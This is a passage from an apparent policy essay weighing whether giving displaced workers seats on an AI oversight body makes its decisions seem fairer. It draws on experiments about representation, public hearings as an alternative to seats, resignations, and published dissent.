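Seating more members of an affected group does not always make a decision look fairer. For *Descriptive Representation and Voter Evaluations of Decision-making Bodies*, Reidinger, Leemann and Slapin (2024) told more than 10,000 people in the UK about an imaginary parliamentary committee whose decisions would become law. They varied the number of women on it and what it decided. The table shows how perceived fairness changed, on a ten-point scale, compared with a mostly male committee.

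| Decision | Equal numbers | Mostly women |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a waiting period for abortion | +1.08 | +1.02 |
| Reject the waiting period | +0.85 | +0.81 |
| Introduce paid menstrual leave | +0.55 | −0.41 |
| Reject paid menstrual leave | +1.16 | +1.25 |

Having equal numbers of men and women on the committee helped in every case. A mostly female committee lost support only when it introduced menstrual leave, the policy respondents were most likely to see as benefiting a particular group. Expanded childcare was an intermediate case, because people thought a mostly female committee that introduced it was no fairer than a mostly male one.

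Compensation for displaced people is also a benefit for a particular group. If displaced people and their allies held most of the votes on a body that awarded it, the public might well think the awards were self-serving. A minority of seats would carry less of this risk, which is another argument for a minority besides the estimate of the share of votes that displaced people's stakes would justify.

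### People who dislike the decision

Acceptance matters most among people who did not get what they wanted. Reidinger and colleagues asked respondents for their opinions before telling them the result, which let them look at this group separately. Supporters of menstrual leave rated its rejection 1.02 points fairer when the committee had equal numbers of men and women, and 1.29 points fairer when most members were women. Opponents rated its introduction 0.34 points fairer with equal numbers but 0.94 points less fair with mostly women. *The Legitimacy of Representation* (Arnesen and Peters, 2018) also found that people in Norway were more willing to accept decisions made by people like themselves, which may make an unwelcome result easier to accept.

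But people can think a process was fair and still not accept its result. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) argues that governments can do little to win acceptance by improving procedures, because whether people accept a decision depends mostly on whether they agree with it. The evidence comes from 27 experiments in Sweden, mainly with high-school students. In nine of them, real school classes received about $290 on average, to either give to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. The researchers randomly assigned how each class would decide, for example by a direct vote or through representatives, and then asked the students whether they accepted the result.

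Esaiasson and colleagues point out that a procedure must first make people think the decision was fair, and that belief must then make them accept it. The overall effect is the product of these two effects, so it can be small even when both are fairly strong. To take invented figures, suppose a seat for a displaced person raises perceived fairness by 0.4 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of perceived fairness raises acceptance by 0.5. The seat would raise acceptance by only 0.2. If getting the decision they wanted raises people's acceptance by 1.0, the seat would make up a fifth of the difference between winners and losers. The large effects on perceived fairness in the studies of women could therefore lead to much smaller effects on acceptance. Arnesen (2017), in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, also found that people thought a decision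 much more acceptable when it went their way.

People who lose also find it hard to believe that anyone listened to them. In a separate article, Esaiasson reports that citizens reward politicians more for listening and explaining than for following majority opinion, but only if they believe the politicians paid attention. A body that oversees AI could therefore gain by having its displaced member explain what she argued for and why she lost to other displaced people, who may trust her account more than an official's.

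None of these experiments involved people whose livelihood depended on the result. The term "losers" in this research covers both a student who wanted a party and a clerk who has lost her career, but the clerk has far more reason to reject a decision she dislikes, even if the process was fair.

### Witnesses may be enough

A body might get much of the same benefit by inviting displaced people to give evidence. *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making* (Rasmussen and Reher, 2022) described parliamentary hearings to more than 9,000 people in the UK, the US and Germany. The hearings were about either tax cuts for hybrid car makers or limits on sugar in drinks. Depending on the version, parliament invited business groups and campaign groups in equal numbers, more of one than the other, or neither.

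On a five-point scale, people rated the process 0.95 points lower when parliament heard from neither business groups nor environmental or consumer groups than when it heard from both equally. The rating fell by 0.49 points when business groups outnumbered the other side, and by 0.33 points when they were the minority. A decision that favoured the outnumbered side did not reliably make up for the drop. Moving from strong opposition to strong support for the decision raised the rating by about 0.65 points. Who gave evidence therefore mattered to people at least as much as whether they agreed with the result. However, Rasmussen and Reher measured perceived fairness rather than acceptance.

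People objected more to business groups dominating because they thought these groups were richer and less representative of society. Those who saw little difference between the two sides in wealth or representativeness hardly cared which one dominated. Seats for displaced people might therefore reassure the public more on a body full of investors and company founders than on one made up of academics. The reaction would also depend on whether people thought the displaced member spoke for many others or only for herself.

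Rasmussen and Reher also review two studies of bodies that more closely resemble an AI regulator. Beyers and Arras (2021) found that people thought no better of an EU agency that consulted only business groups than of one that consulted nobody. Terwel and colleagues (2010) presented students with a fictional body advising on underground carbon dioxide storage. The students were more willing to accept the decision when both industry and environmental groups had taken part than when only one side had. Neither study compared giving people seats with hearing them as witnesses. If witnesses reassure the public as much as members do, a seat is worth its extra cost only when it improves the decision or gives displaced people a say they have a right to.

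### Lending approval to other people's decisions

The main worry is that a seat could make decisions more accepted than they should be. A government that wants to cut support for displaced people could seat one of them, outvote her, and announce that displaced people had helped to make the decision. Sherry Arnstein, an American official who had worked on anti-poverty and housing programmes, described this in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Halfway up her eight-rung ladder is "placation", in which officials put a few hand-picked poor people on a board where the other members can easily outvote them.

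The experiments on women give this worry some support. In the American study, women's presence improved people's opinion of the decision itself only when the decision went against women's interests, and Newswise reports that this effect was twice as strong for men as for women. In the British experiment, equal numbers of women and men helped the committee more when it rejected menstrual leave than when it introduced it. If the same holds for displaced people, a displaced member would help a body most when it decided against displaced people, and would mainly reassure people who still had their jobs.

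These experiments varied how many women were on the panel but not how the women voted, so a respondent could approve of a balanced committee without knowing whether every woman on it had opposed the decision. Researchers could easily test how much this matters by describing the same unpopular decision by an AI regulator in four ways: with no displaced person involved, one as a witness, one as a member who voted for it, or one as a member who voted against it. About 400 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two versions. But if 2% of adults were displaced, a general sample of 1,600 would include only about 32 of them, so the researchers would need a separate sample to learn what displaced people thought.

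#### Leaving or refusing a seat

A member who thinks a body is using her can resign. In October 2020 the digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, which brings together technology companies and campaign groups, because it had not seen the partnership change how the companies behaved. The partnership continued without it. Richard Trumka, then president of the AFL-CIO, left President Trump's manufacturing council in August 2017 over the president's remarks about a white-nationalist rally in Charlottesville. Several company executives had already resigned for similar reasons, and Trump dissolved the council the next day. If a displaced person resigned alone from an AI body, the body would probably continue, as the Partnership on AI did.

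People directly affected by an issue can attract more attention when they resign. In October 2025 four survivors of child sexual exploitation left a panel advising on Britain's national inquiry into grooming gangs. They complained about how officials were treating them and feared that the inquiry would become too broad. The two leading candidates to chair the inquiry withdrew within days. But survivors disagreed about the minister responsible, Jess Phillips. Those who left wanted her to resign, while five others on the panel said they would stay only if she kept her job.

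Unions have sometimes refused seats from the start. The TUC told its members not to serve on the court that Britain's Industrial Relations Act of 1971 created, because it rejected the whole law. The court sat anyway, until a Labour government abolished it in 1974. The TUC could refuse and still have influence because it had millions of members and other ways to put pressure on the government. Displaced people have few other ways to apply pressure, and a minister could offer the seat they refused to someone more agreeable.

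#### Dissent on the record

The usual reply is that a member who stays can dissent. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger did so on the European Commission's 52-person expert group on AI. He had worked on a list of "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but the group dropped the phrase from its 2019 ethics guidelines. Metzinger publicly called the result "ethics washing". As a member, he could tell readers what the group had removed. The AI Act later banned some forms of social scoring, one of the uses he had wanted to rule out, though many others had also campaigned for that.

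Dissent can also be useful to people outside the body. Hannelore Wodtke's lone vote against the German coal commission's report made it harder to claim that the threatened villages had agreed to it. Legislators could likewise use a displaced member's written objection to see which warning a regulator had heard and rejected, and could return to the objection if the warning proved right.

None of this works if the public never learns how the representative of displaced people voted. The NICE chair who mentioned a charity's opinion only to avoid criticism did so in a closed session. A body that publishes only its agreed conclusions can present a member's silence as support. Its rules would have to let the representative publish a dissent alongside the decision and explain it to the people she represents, without revealing confidential evidence. The rules should also stop officials from describing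 her presence as the consent of displaced people. If the body refuses these terms, she has a good reason to turn down the seat.
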